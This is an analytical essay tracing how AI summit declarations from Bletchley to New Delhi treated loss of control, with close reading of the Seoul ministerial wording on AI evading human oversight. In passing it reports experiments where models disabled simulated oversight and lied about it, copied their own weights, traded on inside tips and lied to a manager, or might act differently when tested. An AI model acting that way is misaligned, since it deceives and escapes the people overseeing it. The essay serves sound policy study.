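# Loss-of-control wording in AI summit declarations, from Seoul to New Delhi

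## AI summits and what loss of control means

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union stated that AI systems able or inclined "to evade human oversight" could pose severe risks (Australian Department of Industry, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Ninety countries, the EU and one United Nations agency endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026. That declaration does not use the words "safety" or "risk", or mention AI systems escaping human control (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026).

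Both texts come from one series of summits. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and Britain hosted the Seoul summit together, France called its summit of February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and India called its own the AI Impact Summit. Switzerland is to host the next in 2027. The changing titles reflect a shift in subject. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) write in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, that the series began with the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and had turned by New Delhi to the spread of AI and its use in development. Over the course of the series, governments stopped writing about loss of control in their joint declarations. It is harder to establish which governments wanted the wording, which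 did not, and which merely let it go than to show that it disappeared.

### Loss of control, misuse and malfunction

The usual reference for the term is an expert report that governments initiated at Bletchley. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report, but according to its disclaimer, its contents do not necessarily represent any government's view.

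Both halves of the definition must be met. A system that misbehaves until its operator switches it off may have caused serious trouble, but people have kept control of it.

Misuse is different because a person intends the harm and the AI system helps. For example, a fraudster asks a chatbot to write scam messages, and it does. The system has done what its user asked, so the problem lies with the user and the lack of a safeguard to block the request.

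In an ordinary malfunction, an AI system makes a mistake and causes harm that nobody wants. The documented failures that Bengio and colleagues list include an AI system that cited a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers. Such an error can cost a customer money and damage the company's reputation, but the company can still correct or withdraw the system.

Loss of control can happen without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues class it as a malfunction, in a separate section from reliability failures such as the invented fare. It differs from those failures in that operators can no longer correct the system. For example, a system might copy itself to computers its operator does not manage and keep running after the operator tries to shut it down. Experiments they cite have produced parts of this scenario. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to reach it "at all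 costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. In another experiment, a model copied to new servers what the researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

These were laboratory settings. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of that time could not bring about the full scenario. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an August 2026 survey of the field, covers newer work on behaviour that undermines control but still treats the findings as evidence about component capabilities.

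The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes three conditions that would all have to be met for the full loss-of-control scenario to occur. The system would need the capability to undermine control, which includes concealing what it is doing, carrying out long plans, and frustrating attempts to stop it. It would also need a propensity to use that capability, since a system can be able to do something and hardly ever do it. And people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the opportunity, for example with access to computing power or permission to run code and move money. The Seoul ministers put both "capability" and "propensity" into their sentence, and the two call for different tests. Evaluators measure capability by finding out what a model can do when pushed, while a test of propensity has to show how often, and why, the model does such things when nobody has asked.

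The propensity could come from misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers, its users or society intend. Training can produce this by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The experiment involved no loss of control, but a far more capable system with a similarly mistaken goal might have reason to resist correction, because correction would stop it reaching the goal. The phrase "alignment with human intent" in the Bletchley Declaration refers to this problem.

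The categories overlap in some cases. A person could deliberately build or instruct a system to escape control, which would be both misuse and loss of control. Control can also be lost more slowly, without any system resisting it, if people hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer take them back. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and set it aside in their section on the subject, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both the passive and the active kind in its definition. A sentence in a declaration about excessive reliance on AI would therefore count as a reference to loss of control only under the wider definition. The Seoul wording is about the active kind, so the narrower definition is better for tracking that wording from one summit to the next.

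Experts also disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some consider it implausible, while others take even human extinction seriously as a possible outcome. A government may therefore leave the subject out of a declaration because of how it sincerely judges the evidence, or for other reasons, and readers cannot tell which from the text alone.

### How governments write a summit declaration

The host government drafts the declaration and sends it to the governments it has invited. They send back comments, and the host revises the draft until enough of them, including those it most wants, will endorse it. On 10 February 2026, eight days before the New Delhi summit opened, the secretariat of the EU Council, where member states' governments meet, sent national delegates an unfinished draft of that summit's declaration (Council of the European Union, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026).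 The covering note called the text "revised", so there had been at least one earlier version. The draft had the word "number" in brackets where the number of participating countries belonged, and it listed the endorsing countries as A, B and C.

Endorsing a declaration creates no legal duty. At New Delhi, governments emphasised this by labelling most of the frameworks they mentioned as voluntary, and several as "voluntary and non-binding". In earlier texts, governments kept the same freedom by choosing verbs such as affirm, recognise, resolve and encourage.

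Governments negotiate the wording of summit declarations, even though it binds nobody, partly because other people quote it later. When journalists at the news site Transformer obtained a draft of the Paris statement, they compared it with what France and other governments had endorsed at Bletchley and Seoul, and listed what was missing. Bengio and colleagues cite the Bletchley Declaration, including its reference to "issues of control", to explain the scope of their own report. Once governments have agreed on a phrase, officials and campaigners can cite it as a precedent, and a later host who leaves it out may have to explain why.

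A government that dislikes a sentence in a summit declaration can ask the host to change it. The more the host wants that government to sign, the more weight the request carries. Before the Paris summit, Transformer's journalists judged that an American refusal to sign would be a "huge blow" to the French organisers, which suggests that American objections carried considerable weight. If bargaining fails, or a government prefers not to try it, the government can refuse to sign, as the United States and Britain both did in Paris. Singh and colleagues quote Britain's explanation that the statement offered too little clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security.

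Countries can also join a declaration after the summit. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers, while the foreign ministry's copy lists 92. The three additions are Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, which presumably joined after the first list went out. Counts of endorsers in news reports and commentary therefore depend on the date of the list, and also on whether the writer counts the EU as a country.

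Governments negotiate summit declarations mostly in private. They publish the agreed text without the rejected versions or the comments that changed them, so readers can't tell from the final text whether a government struck out a missing phrase or nobody proposed it. Singh and colleagues write that India stayed engaged with AI safety in a working group but did not push to include it in the New Delhi declaration. If they are right, this lack of effort partly explains the declaration's wording and would have left very little written record.

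Three kinds of evidence let outsiders see some of what happened, and each has limits.

Leaked drafts are the most direct evidence of how the wording changed. Transformer's *Leaked* reproduces a full draft of the Paris statement, obtained from several sources and dated 30 January 2025, eleven days before the summit began. Readers can compare it line by line with the final statement. But the draft doesn't show who asked for which wording, and the French government did not reply to the journalists' request for comment.

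The EU has to consult its member states about a summit draft, so the EU Council numbers and files it. The New Delhi draft is marked LIMITE, which restricts its circulation, and carries a notice that it is for "a specific community of recipients". It is authentic and dated, but it contains the host's text without national comments. Like the Paris leak, it comes from the last fortnight before the summit, by which time governments may have settled the difficult points.

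Abhishek Singh, who runs the Indian government's AI programme and was a lead organiser of the New Delhi summit, said in an interview for Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park". He added that organisers still recognised the risks, but that over the previous two years "the worst has not come true". The interview is good evidence of how an organiser saw the subject a few days before the summit. It is weaker evidence about any particular sentence in the declaration, because an official defending an agenda in public has reasons to present it as the natural direction of events, and because Singh was describing his own side of a negotiation with dozens of other parties.

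### The Bletchley Declaration

Wording on control first appeared at the first summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. They include China, the United States, India, France, South Korea and Britain, so every government that has since hosted a summit had endorsed the original language. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are also listed. Russia is not, although it later endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

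The Declaration opens with the benefits of AI, then turns to risks in everyday uses and lists many matters that need attention, including fairness, privacy and "appropriate human oversight". In this list, human oversight is a principle of good practice, like transparency and data protection. The phrase does not refer to loss of control, where systems might evade their overseers.

In the next paragraph, on frontier AI, the governments wrote that substantial risks may arise from "potential intentional misuse" or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They explained that the capabilities of these models are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about the amplification of risks such as disinformation. In the strongest language in the text, they also referred to the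 potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

Britain convened the summit as host and published the Declaration as its own policy paper. In a written statement to the UK Parliament afterward, ministers called the Declaration a landmark and reported on it together with "our work against each of our Summit objectives". They said that in preparation they had gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders and encouraged leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. *Bletchley Declaration signed at UK AI Safety Summit*, written by McCarron for the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes the government's comment that the Declaration "fulfils key summit objectives" by establishing shared agreement and responsibility on risks, opportunities and scientific collaboration.

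Britain had sought agreement on the risks of frontier AI and was satisfied with what it got. Neither ministers' praise nor the published text shows whether British officials wrote the words "issues of control", accepted them from someone else, or began with blunter wording and softened it to keep a reluctant government on board. British authorship is the most likely guess, since the host normally drafts the text.

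### Four questions for each text

Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety across the summits and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. The decline is real, but the count is a poor guide to how the summits treated loss of control. Their Seoul figure is for the declaration that leaders adopted on 21 May 2024, which doesn't mention systems evading oversight. That wording is in the separate statement that ministers agreed the next day. "Safety" can also refer to a wide range of problems, from biased hiring software to engineered viruses.

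Four questions get closer to the point:

1. Do the governments name the hazard, in words that separate it from misuse and from ordinary malfunction?
2. Do they explain how it could arise?
3. Do they call it severe?
4. Do they give anyone a task because of it?

At Bletchley, the governments named the hazard cautiously, referring to "issues of control" rather than "loss of control". Transformer's journalists later wrote that the Declaration had acknowledged concerns about loss of control, which is a fair but slightly generous reading. The Declaration contrasts these issues with "intentional misuse", so the governments clearly had in mind a danger that doesn't require anyone to intend harm. It is much less clear how this danger differs from ordinary malfunction. An "issue of control" could be a system that nobody can shut down or a chatbot that ignores an instruction, since both relate to alignment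 with human intent. This breadth presumably helped governments with very different views of the danger accept the phrase.

The Bletchley Declaration says very little about how loss of control could arise. It says that AI capabilities are poorly understood and hard to predict, which is a reason people might be caught unprepared but doesn't explain how a system would escape their control. It doesn't mention deception, self-copying or the disabling of safeguards. Ministers in Seoul later added details of this kind.

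The governments acknowledged that AI could cause severe harm. "Catastrophic" is about as strong a word as diplomats will endorse, and the phrase "deliberate or unintentional" extends it beyond misuse. But the sentence covers harm from the models' most significant capabilities in general and doesn't single out loss of control as the likely source. A government worried only about biological weapons or cyberattacks could have sincerely endorsed it.

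The governments encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". This is the second mention of control in the Declaration and the only one tied to a requested action. The preceding sentence assigns developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through safety testing, evaluations and other measures. The governments themselves took on the work of identifying shared risks, building a common scientific understanding of them, and developing policies suited to each country, while recognising that their approaches might differ. They named no level of risk at which a developer should stop, and they set no dates apart from a hope of meeting again in 2024. The Declaration does not include two of the summit's more practical results, an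 understanding that states would test new models before release and the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio was to lead.

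## Seoul, May 2024: ministers name AI that evades human oversight

Over two days in May 2024, the Seoul summit produced a declaration by leaders, a set of promises by companies, and a statement by ministers. Only the ministers referred to AI systems that evade human oversight.

On 21 May, leaders at the AI Seoul Summit adopted the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024). They represented Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" and supported the creation of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. In an annex, they said they wanted an international network to advance the science of AI safety. Neither document mentions loss of control. The leaders wrote of a "broad range of risks"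 but gave no example of how frontier AI could do serious harm.

On the same day, 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit and to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, but no government promised anything as firm in Seoul. They do not specify which severe risks they cover, and mention neither loss of control nor weapons, so a company could leave either out of its framework and still claim to have kept its promises.

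Companies also adopted the Seoul AI Business Pledge at a side event on 22 May. The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024) describes the pledge as a promise of safe and sustainable development. It is separate from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, although some companies joined both.

### Paragraph 1.4, phrase by phrase

On 22 May, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit agreed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). In paragraph 1.4, under the heading "Safety", they recognised that severe risks could come from a model's potential "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They listed three ways this might happen: a system could get round its safeguards, manipulate and deceive people, or replicate and adapt autonomously without permission.

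Most of this vocabulary came from research on how to test AI models. The closest single source is *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a May 2023 paper by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. They proposed that developers test frontier models both for dangerous capabilities and for the propensity to apply them harmfully. They named "misuse or misalignment" as the two sources of extreme risk, a pairing the ministers repeated in 1.4, and wrote about a misaligned system "evading human oversight".

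Evaluators can test what a model is able to do (its capability) while ignoring what it tends to do (its propensity). In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) asked AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser) to attempt a phishing attack. The underlying models sometimes refused. The researchers then replaced "I cannot complete this task" with a sentence announcing a plan and let the model continue, because they wanted to know whether it could do the task. A test of propensity would have counted the refusals as results.

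The ministers' phrase "capability or propensity" covers a model that could evade oversight but has never tried, as well as one that tries and fails. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is stricter because, in the scenarios it considers, a system must both have control-undermining capabilities and use them. On that view the ministers' "or" is too broad, since a system that keeps trying to escape but lacks the capability is not yet a severe risk. Its attempts would still be a warning, and a government that waited for evidence of both capability and propensity might learn of the danger late.

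In 1.4, "safeguard circumvention" refers to what the model itself does. For example, a developer might run an agent on a computer with no internet connection and log its commands. The agent would circumvent a safeguard if it found a software flaw that let it reach the network, or if it stopped the log from recording. Shevlane and colleagues had listed both abilities, breaking out of a local environment and exploiting gaps in monitoring. The term can also describe what users do. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) reports that people using basic prompts broke a model's safeguards immediately, while more sophisticated techniques took a couple of hours.

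A model could manipulate or deceive the people overseeing it, for example by giving a false account of its actions or talking an engineer into granting it access. British officials had shown an example at Bletchley, which the UK AI Safety Institute later described. Researchers at Apollo Research had a language model act as a stock trader in a simulated company. They told it that insider trading was illegal, put it under pressure to make money, and had a "colleague" pass it an inside tip. It traded on the tip 70% of the time. When its manager asked whether it had inside information, it frequently lied, having reasoned in a private notepad that it was better not to admit it. The institute cautioned that this single demonstration in an artificial setting did not indicate how often such behaviour would occur in real use. By 2026 the same institute was reporting "potentially deceptive behaviours"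 by agents in its own cyber tests, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

The third item, "autonomous replication and adaptation", is a technical term. Kinniment and colleagues, who worked at an evaluation group called ARC Evals (now METR), defined it as the ability to do all of the following without help:

- earn an income, whether from freelance jobs or from crime online
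- spend what it has on extra computing power
- set up working copies of itself on other machines, and upgrade itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

Their paper dates from December 2023, but the term is a little older. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey from that October, attributes it to ARC Evals. Shevlane and colleagues had described much the same abilities in May, calling them "self-proliferation".

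Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks they considered easier than replicating in the real world. The agents completed only the easiest, such as searching a computer's files for a password. One of the hardest tasks was to steal login details by email from a student who had agreed to take part. An agent took more than a hundred actions on it but researched a different person with the same name. The researchers concluded that these agents were "far from capable" of autonomous replication and adaptation, but warned that their tests could not rule it out for the next generation of models.

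The ministers used the term somewhat differently from the researchers. Kinniment and colleagues did not require a system to escape from its developer, so that their threshold would still be useful if someone had stolen or leaked the model. The ministers listed replication as a means of evading oversight, which suggests escape. The meaning of "adaptation" may also have changed. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) refers to systems "autonomously replicating, and adapting to human attempts to intervene". That kind of adaptation is closer to the ministers' concern than dropping an unprofitable line of freelance work.

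The ministers qualified replication and adaptation with the words "without explicit human approval or permission", which excludes ordinary cases such as an operator telling a system to start more copies of itself to serve more customers. The phrase was probably modelled on a statement that scientists agreed in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out self-copying and self-improvement by AI systems "without explicit human approval and assistance". The wording is close and the two texts are about ten weeks apart, but no published document connects them. Officials who wanted to exclude authorised copying could have chosen similar words independently.

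In paragraph W2, the ministers also noted the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), to which 75 experts contributed under Bengio's chairmanship. The report listed several abilities that could disproportionately increase the risk of loss of control, including persuasion, the exploitation of software flaws, and the capabilities needed "to autonomously replicate and adapt". It found broad agreement that the AI systems then known posed no significant risk of loss of control, because their abilities were too limited. Experts were divided over future systems and had no agreed method for settling the question. The ministers' statement that severe risks "could be posed" by a "potential" capability is consistent with this evidence.

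The ministerial statement refers to AI that evades human oversight and does not use the words "loss of control". A system can evade oversight for a while and still be switched off by its operator, so the ministers described an earlier and less final stage of the danger, which is also easier to test for.

### Weapons in paragraph 1.3, evasion in 1.4

In the preceding paragraph, 1.3, the ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's capability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They used the same construction for evading oversight, writing "such severe risks could be posed" in both sentences. They gave no other examples of severe risk, omitting cyberattacks, which governments had singled out at Bletchley along with biotechnology. The ministers thus gave equal rank to evading oversight, a danger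 whose plausibility experts disputed, and to chemical and biological weapons, which governments had long treated as a matter of international security.

In paragraph 1.3, the ministers wrote only about capability. This makes sense, because a terrorist who asks a model for help already has the harmful intention, so the model only needs to be able to assist. When a system evades oversight, its own tendencies are part of the danger.

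They also proposed different responses. For weapons, the ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 and international human rights law. Treaties already prohibited making nerve agents, with or without help from an AI model, so governments could rely on rules they had accepted long before. The ministers cited no treaty in 1.4, and governments had no comparable convention on AI systems that deceive their operators or copy themselves.

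The ministers instead asked for "further empirical data" on the risks from models with highly advanced agentic capabilities, meaning the ability to plan and act over many steps. The interim scientific report had just described how little research existed on the likelihood of loss of control, which suggests that the ministers were responding to a gap in the evidence rather than postponing the subject. In the same sentence, without waiting for that data, they acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of these models and proposed working with developers on safeguards.

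The ministers gave one example of a safeguard, "the capacity for meaningful human oversight". This is slightly circular as an answer to systems that evade oversight, because oversight helps only if the overseers can keep up with the system. Another demonstration for the Bletchley summit showed why that may be hard. Redwood Research had a highly capable model write code containing deliberate security flaws and asked a weaker model to find them. The UK AI Safety Institute reported that the weaker model missed the flaws around half the time.

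### The promise to identify thresholds

The statement's most concrete plan is in paragraph W3, under the heading "Way Forward". The ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit, which opened less than nine months later.

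Defining a capability and setting a threshold for it are related tasks, but they require different kinds of judgement. A definition describes what a model can do in terms that evaluators can check. The four abilities that make up autonomous replication and adaptation could serve as one. A threshold would then specify how many of those abilities, at what rate of success, make a model too dangerous without further protection. Researchers can help with the definition, but choosing an acceptable level of risk is largely a political decision.

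"Absent appropriate mitigations" means that evaluators should consider a model without its safeguards. A model that could help make a biological weapon would cross the threshold even if its developer had trained it to refuse such requests. The developer could presumably still release it once safeguards had reduced the risk. In this sense, the ministers were promising to identify when safeguards become necessary, not to ban models that cross the threshold.

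The ministers gave no figures for "severe". Shevlane and colleagues had described extreme risks in terms of tens of thousands of lives lost, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Tests may also understate what a model can do. Kinniment and colleagues stressed that their results applied to the particular agents they had built and did not set an upper limit on the danger from the underlying model. Someone else could train the model further or give it better tools, so a model that passed a government's test might cross the threshold months later. Propensity is even harder to measure, because a model that deceives its overseers might also behave well when it recognises a test. Shevlane and colleagues included the ability to tell testing from deployment in their list of dangerous capabilities.

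The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described the plan in stronger terms than the ministers had, announcing that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers had written only that they "plan to collaborate" on thresholds, with an ambition to produce proposals. They named no government to lead the work and did not say what anyone would have to do when a model crossed a threshold. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, said companies would establish levels of risk "beyond which they won't release their models". She said countries would "set thresholds where risks become severe", but gave no consequence for crossing them. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* said the ministerial statement "lacked specificity".

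Even so, the ministers answered each of the four questions set out earlier more fully than Bletchley had. Their wording distinguishes the hazard from an ordinary malfunction, since a system that evades oversight is doing more than making a mistake. It distinguishes the hazard less clearly from misuse, because it would also cover a capable model that evades its overseers on a person's orders. The ministers explained how evasion could happen, naming three means that evaluators were already studying, but they mentioned misalignment only once and did not explain why a system would evade oversight. They applied the word "severe" directly to this danger, whereas the Bletchley governments had written of catastrophic harm in general. They also set themselves work in response, with a date, though only as an ambition.

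### Who endorsed the ministerial statement

The ministers who endorsed the statement came from Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. A representative of the European Union joined them. Compared with the original Bletchley list, Brazil, China and Ireland are missing, while Mexico and New Zealand are new.

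France and India, which hosted the next two summits, both endorsed the sentence on evading human oversight. The United States and Switzerland, the host for 2027, also endorsed it, so none of these governments could later say the wording was agreed without them.

India was not among the ten countries at the leaders' session, but the next day it endorsed the ministerial statement, which is longer and more specific. Commentary that counts only the leaders' declaration therefore lists India as absent from Seoul. Sources also differ on how many countries endorsed the ministerial statement. The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted* gives 28, a figure that seems to include the EU.

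### What is known about the co-chairs

Britain and South Korea co-chaired the summit, and in paragraph W1 the ministers commended both for their work on "safety, and sustainability and resilience". Public documents do not show which of the two drafted paragraph 1.4.

There is good circumstantial evidence that the wording came from Britain. In November 2023, six months before Seoul, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* listed what Britain's new institute would test, including "abilities and tendencies that might lead to loss of control", such as deceiving human operators and replicating autonomously. "Abilities and tendencies" means much the same as "capability or propensity". Britain also provided the secretariat for the interim scientific report. After the summit, the British press release highlighted AI's "ability to evade human oversight" in its first paragraph on the statement's contents.

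The vocabulary was in wide use by then, however, and the US government, like Britain's, had access to people who knew it well. Paul Christiano co-wrote both *Model evaluation for extreme risks* and the METR paper. By the time the interim scientific report came out, he had joined the US AI Safety Institute, according to the report's list of contributors. American officials could have proposed the wording as easily as British ones, but British authorship is still the better guess because Britain was co-chair.

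South Korea's role is less clear. Lee Jong-Ho, its science minister, wrote in a foreword to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that concerns included "the possibility of autonomous systems exceeding human control". Donelan's foreword to the same report has no such sentence, which suggests that South Korea had its own interest in the subject. At the close of the summit, though, Lee talked about cooperation among safety institutes and about low-power AI chips. The Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, put the chips in its headline. The ministers had encouraged the use of such chips in paragraph 2.4, which looks like a South Korean contribution. Abroad, The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) emphasised severe risks and quoted the passage on evading oversight at length.

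No draft of the ministerial statement is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone objected to paragraph 1.4, whether an earlier version used the words "loss of control", or which government wanted the request for more data.

### China's absence from the list

China took part in the ministers' day but did not endorse the statement. It does not appear in the statement's own list of endorsing governments or in the list that Britain published the same day. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also reported that China was present at the meetings and "is not part of the agreements". According to the British press release, Chinese representatives from government, universities, civil society and companies attended in person and joined the discussions on AI safety. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024* says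 that Chinese representatives signed ministerial and business statements, which is incorrect for the ministerial statement.

None of these accounts gives China's reason, and Beijing has not explained it publicly. Several facts make it less likely that China objected to the subject itself. It had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to "issues of control", six months earlier. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the advisory panel for the interim scientific report. In March 2024 senior Chinese officials had met the scientists who drew up the Beijing red lines, including the one against unauthorised self-copying, and "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. That account comes from the scientists' side, and the officials' enthusiasm committed their government to very little.

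China may have objected to another part of the text, such as its references to international human rights law, external evaluation of models, or shared work on thresholds. The reason may also have been procedural, since no Chinese official had attended the leaders' session the day before and China may have had little say in the drafting. The available evidence does not favour any of these explanations over the others.

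## June 2024 to January 2025: the promised risk thresholds and France's new agenda

The Seoul ministers had hoped to develop proposals on risk thresholds before the French summit. When it opened on 10 February 2025, governments had published no joint proposal. Officials and researchers had kept discussing the subject, but in settings where nobody had a mandate to reach an agreement. Meanwhile, France had redesigned the summit around other subjects.

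### What became of the thresholds

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises its mostly wealthy member countries on policy, took up the question first. It held a public consultation from 26 July to 10 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on OECD inquiry into establishing risk thresholds*. *Seeking your views*, the OECD's notice inviting responses, said that 27 countries and 16 companies had "committed to setting risk thresholds" in Seoul. This overstated the countries' position, because they had stated only an ambition.

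That autumn, Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed experts on how far they agreed with 98 statements. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) defined a risk threshold by the probability and severity of harm, and a capability threshold by what a model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate. It defined a "red line" as a capability that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

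Respondents generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that companies should disclose any breach. They did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold, or on what a company should do after a breach beyond reporting it. Some doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked directly whether thresholds were suitable and may have implied that they were desirable. The survey gave governments some support for using thresholds but did not provide a specific one to adopt.

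The researchers presented preliminary results to an OECD expert group in November 2024, according to a meeting summary (OECD, 2025), so some findings were circulating before the Paris summit. The full results came out in August 2025, six months after the summit. Even then, Schuett and colleagues wrote that it "remains unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate".

### The San Francisco meeting

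The international network of AI safety institutes, which leaders had called for in Seoul, first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The United States hosted the meeting and chaired the network. The other members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU. The network included nine of the 27 countries that had endorsed the ministerial statement. India was not a member.

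The *FACT SHEET* from NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute, lists three topics for the meeting: synthetic content (AI-made images, audio and text), model testing, and risk assessment. Governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. The American, British and Singaporean institutes also reported on the network's first joint test, of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The test covered the model's general academic knowledge, tendency to make things up, and performance in several languages.

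The tests were meant to show how small differences in method change the results, and none measured whether a model would evade oversight. Studying method first was sensible, because institutes that got different results from a test of general knowledge would struggle to agree on whether a model was inclined to deceive its overseers.

The work on risk assessment was closest to the Seoul promise. The EU's AI Office coordinated a joint statement with Britain, according to the European Commission. In this *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed that assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. They proposed no thresholds, and mentioned them only as an example of what assessors might compare a risk with ("tolerance levels or thresholds").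 Each member remained free to apply its own assessments.

The members did not mention loss of control, deception or autonomous replication. They wrote that advanced systems can be "used and misused, accidentally or intentionally" in ways that are hard to predict, but that phrase describes what people do with the systems. They cited the Bletchley Declaration, the annex to the Seoul leaders' declaration and the companies' commitments, but not the ministerial statement, which has a sentence on evading human oversight. These omissions may not have been deliberate, since the network grew out of the leaders' annex and a general method should work for any risk. In reports of the meeting, the closest remark to loss of control came from Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. TIME reported that she urged delegates to make sure "AI is serving people, not the other way around".

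Delegates were also due to discuss how to advance the work on risk assessment before the Paris summit. No public proposal on thresholds followed. In its *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, asked the Seoul signatories to agree at the summit on next steps, "beginning with risk thresholds".

On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, the OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute held an official side event near Paris. The programme, the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), describes an "ongoing international conversation" about whether thresholds could be useful, a question the ministers had treated as settled nine months earlier. The first panel was called "Why (or why not) thresholds?"

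Participants compared AI with aviation, where American regulators require the chance of a catastrophic failure to be at most one in a billion per flight hour. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some argued that frontier AI is too new and too general for numbers like these. Others replied that nuclear power had also been new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

Participants in the discussions summarised by the OECD noted that AI developers often set capability thresholds for "autonomy risks" as well as for weapons and cyberattacks. Some warned against applying one standard to all three, because cybercrime is well established while autonomy risks are newer. The OECD summary concludes that the discussions "started this urgent process", although the ministers had wanted proposals by then.

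Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had gone further than the governments, publishing safety frameworks with their own thresholds. Britain's technology secretary had said in Seoul that her country would keep "the leading role" in advancing the discussions. Her government lost office in July 2024. Britain's institute continued the work under the next government, but did so through panels and research.

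### From "safety" to "action"

France had renamed its summit the "AI Action Summit" before the Seoul meeting ended, and the UK government used the new name in its press release of 22 May 2024. Pouget (2024) pointed out in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that South Korea had already left "safety" out of the title of its own summit.

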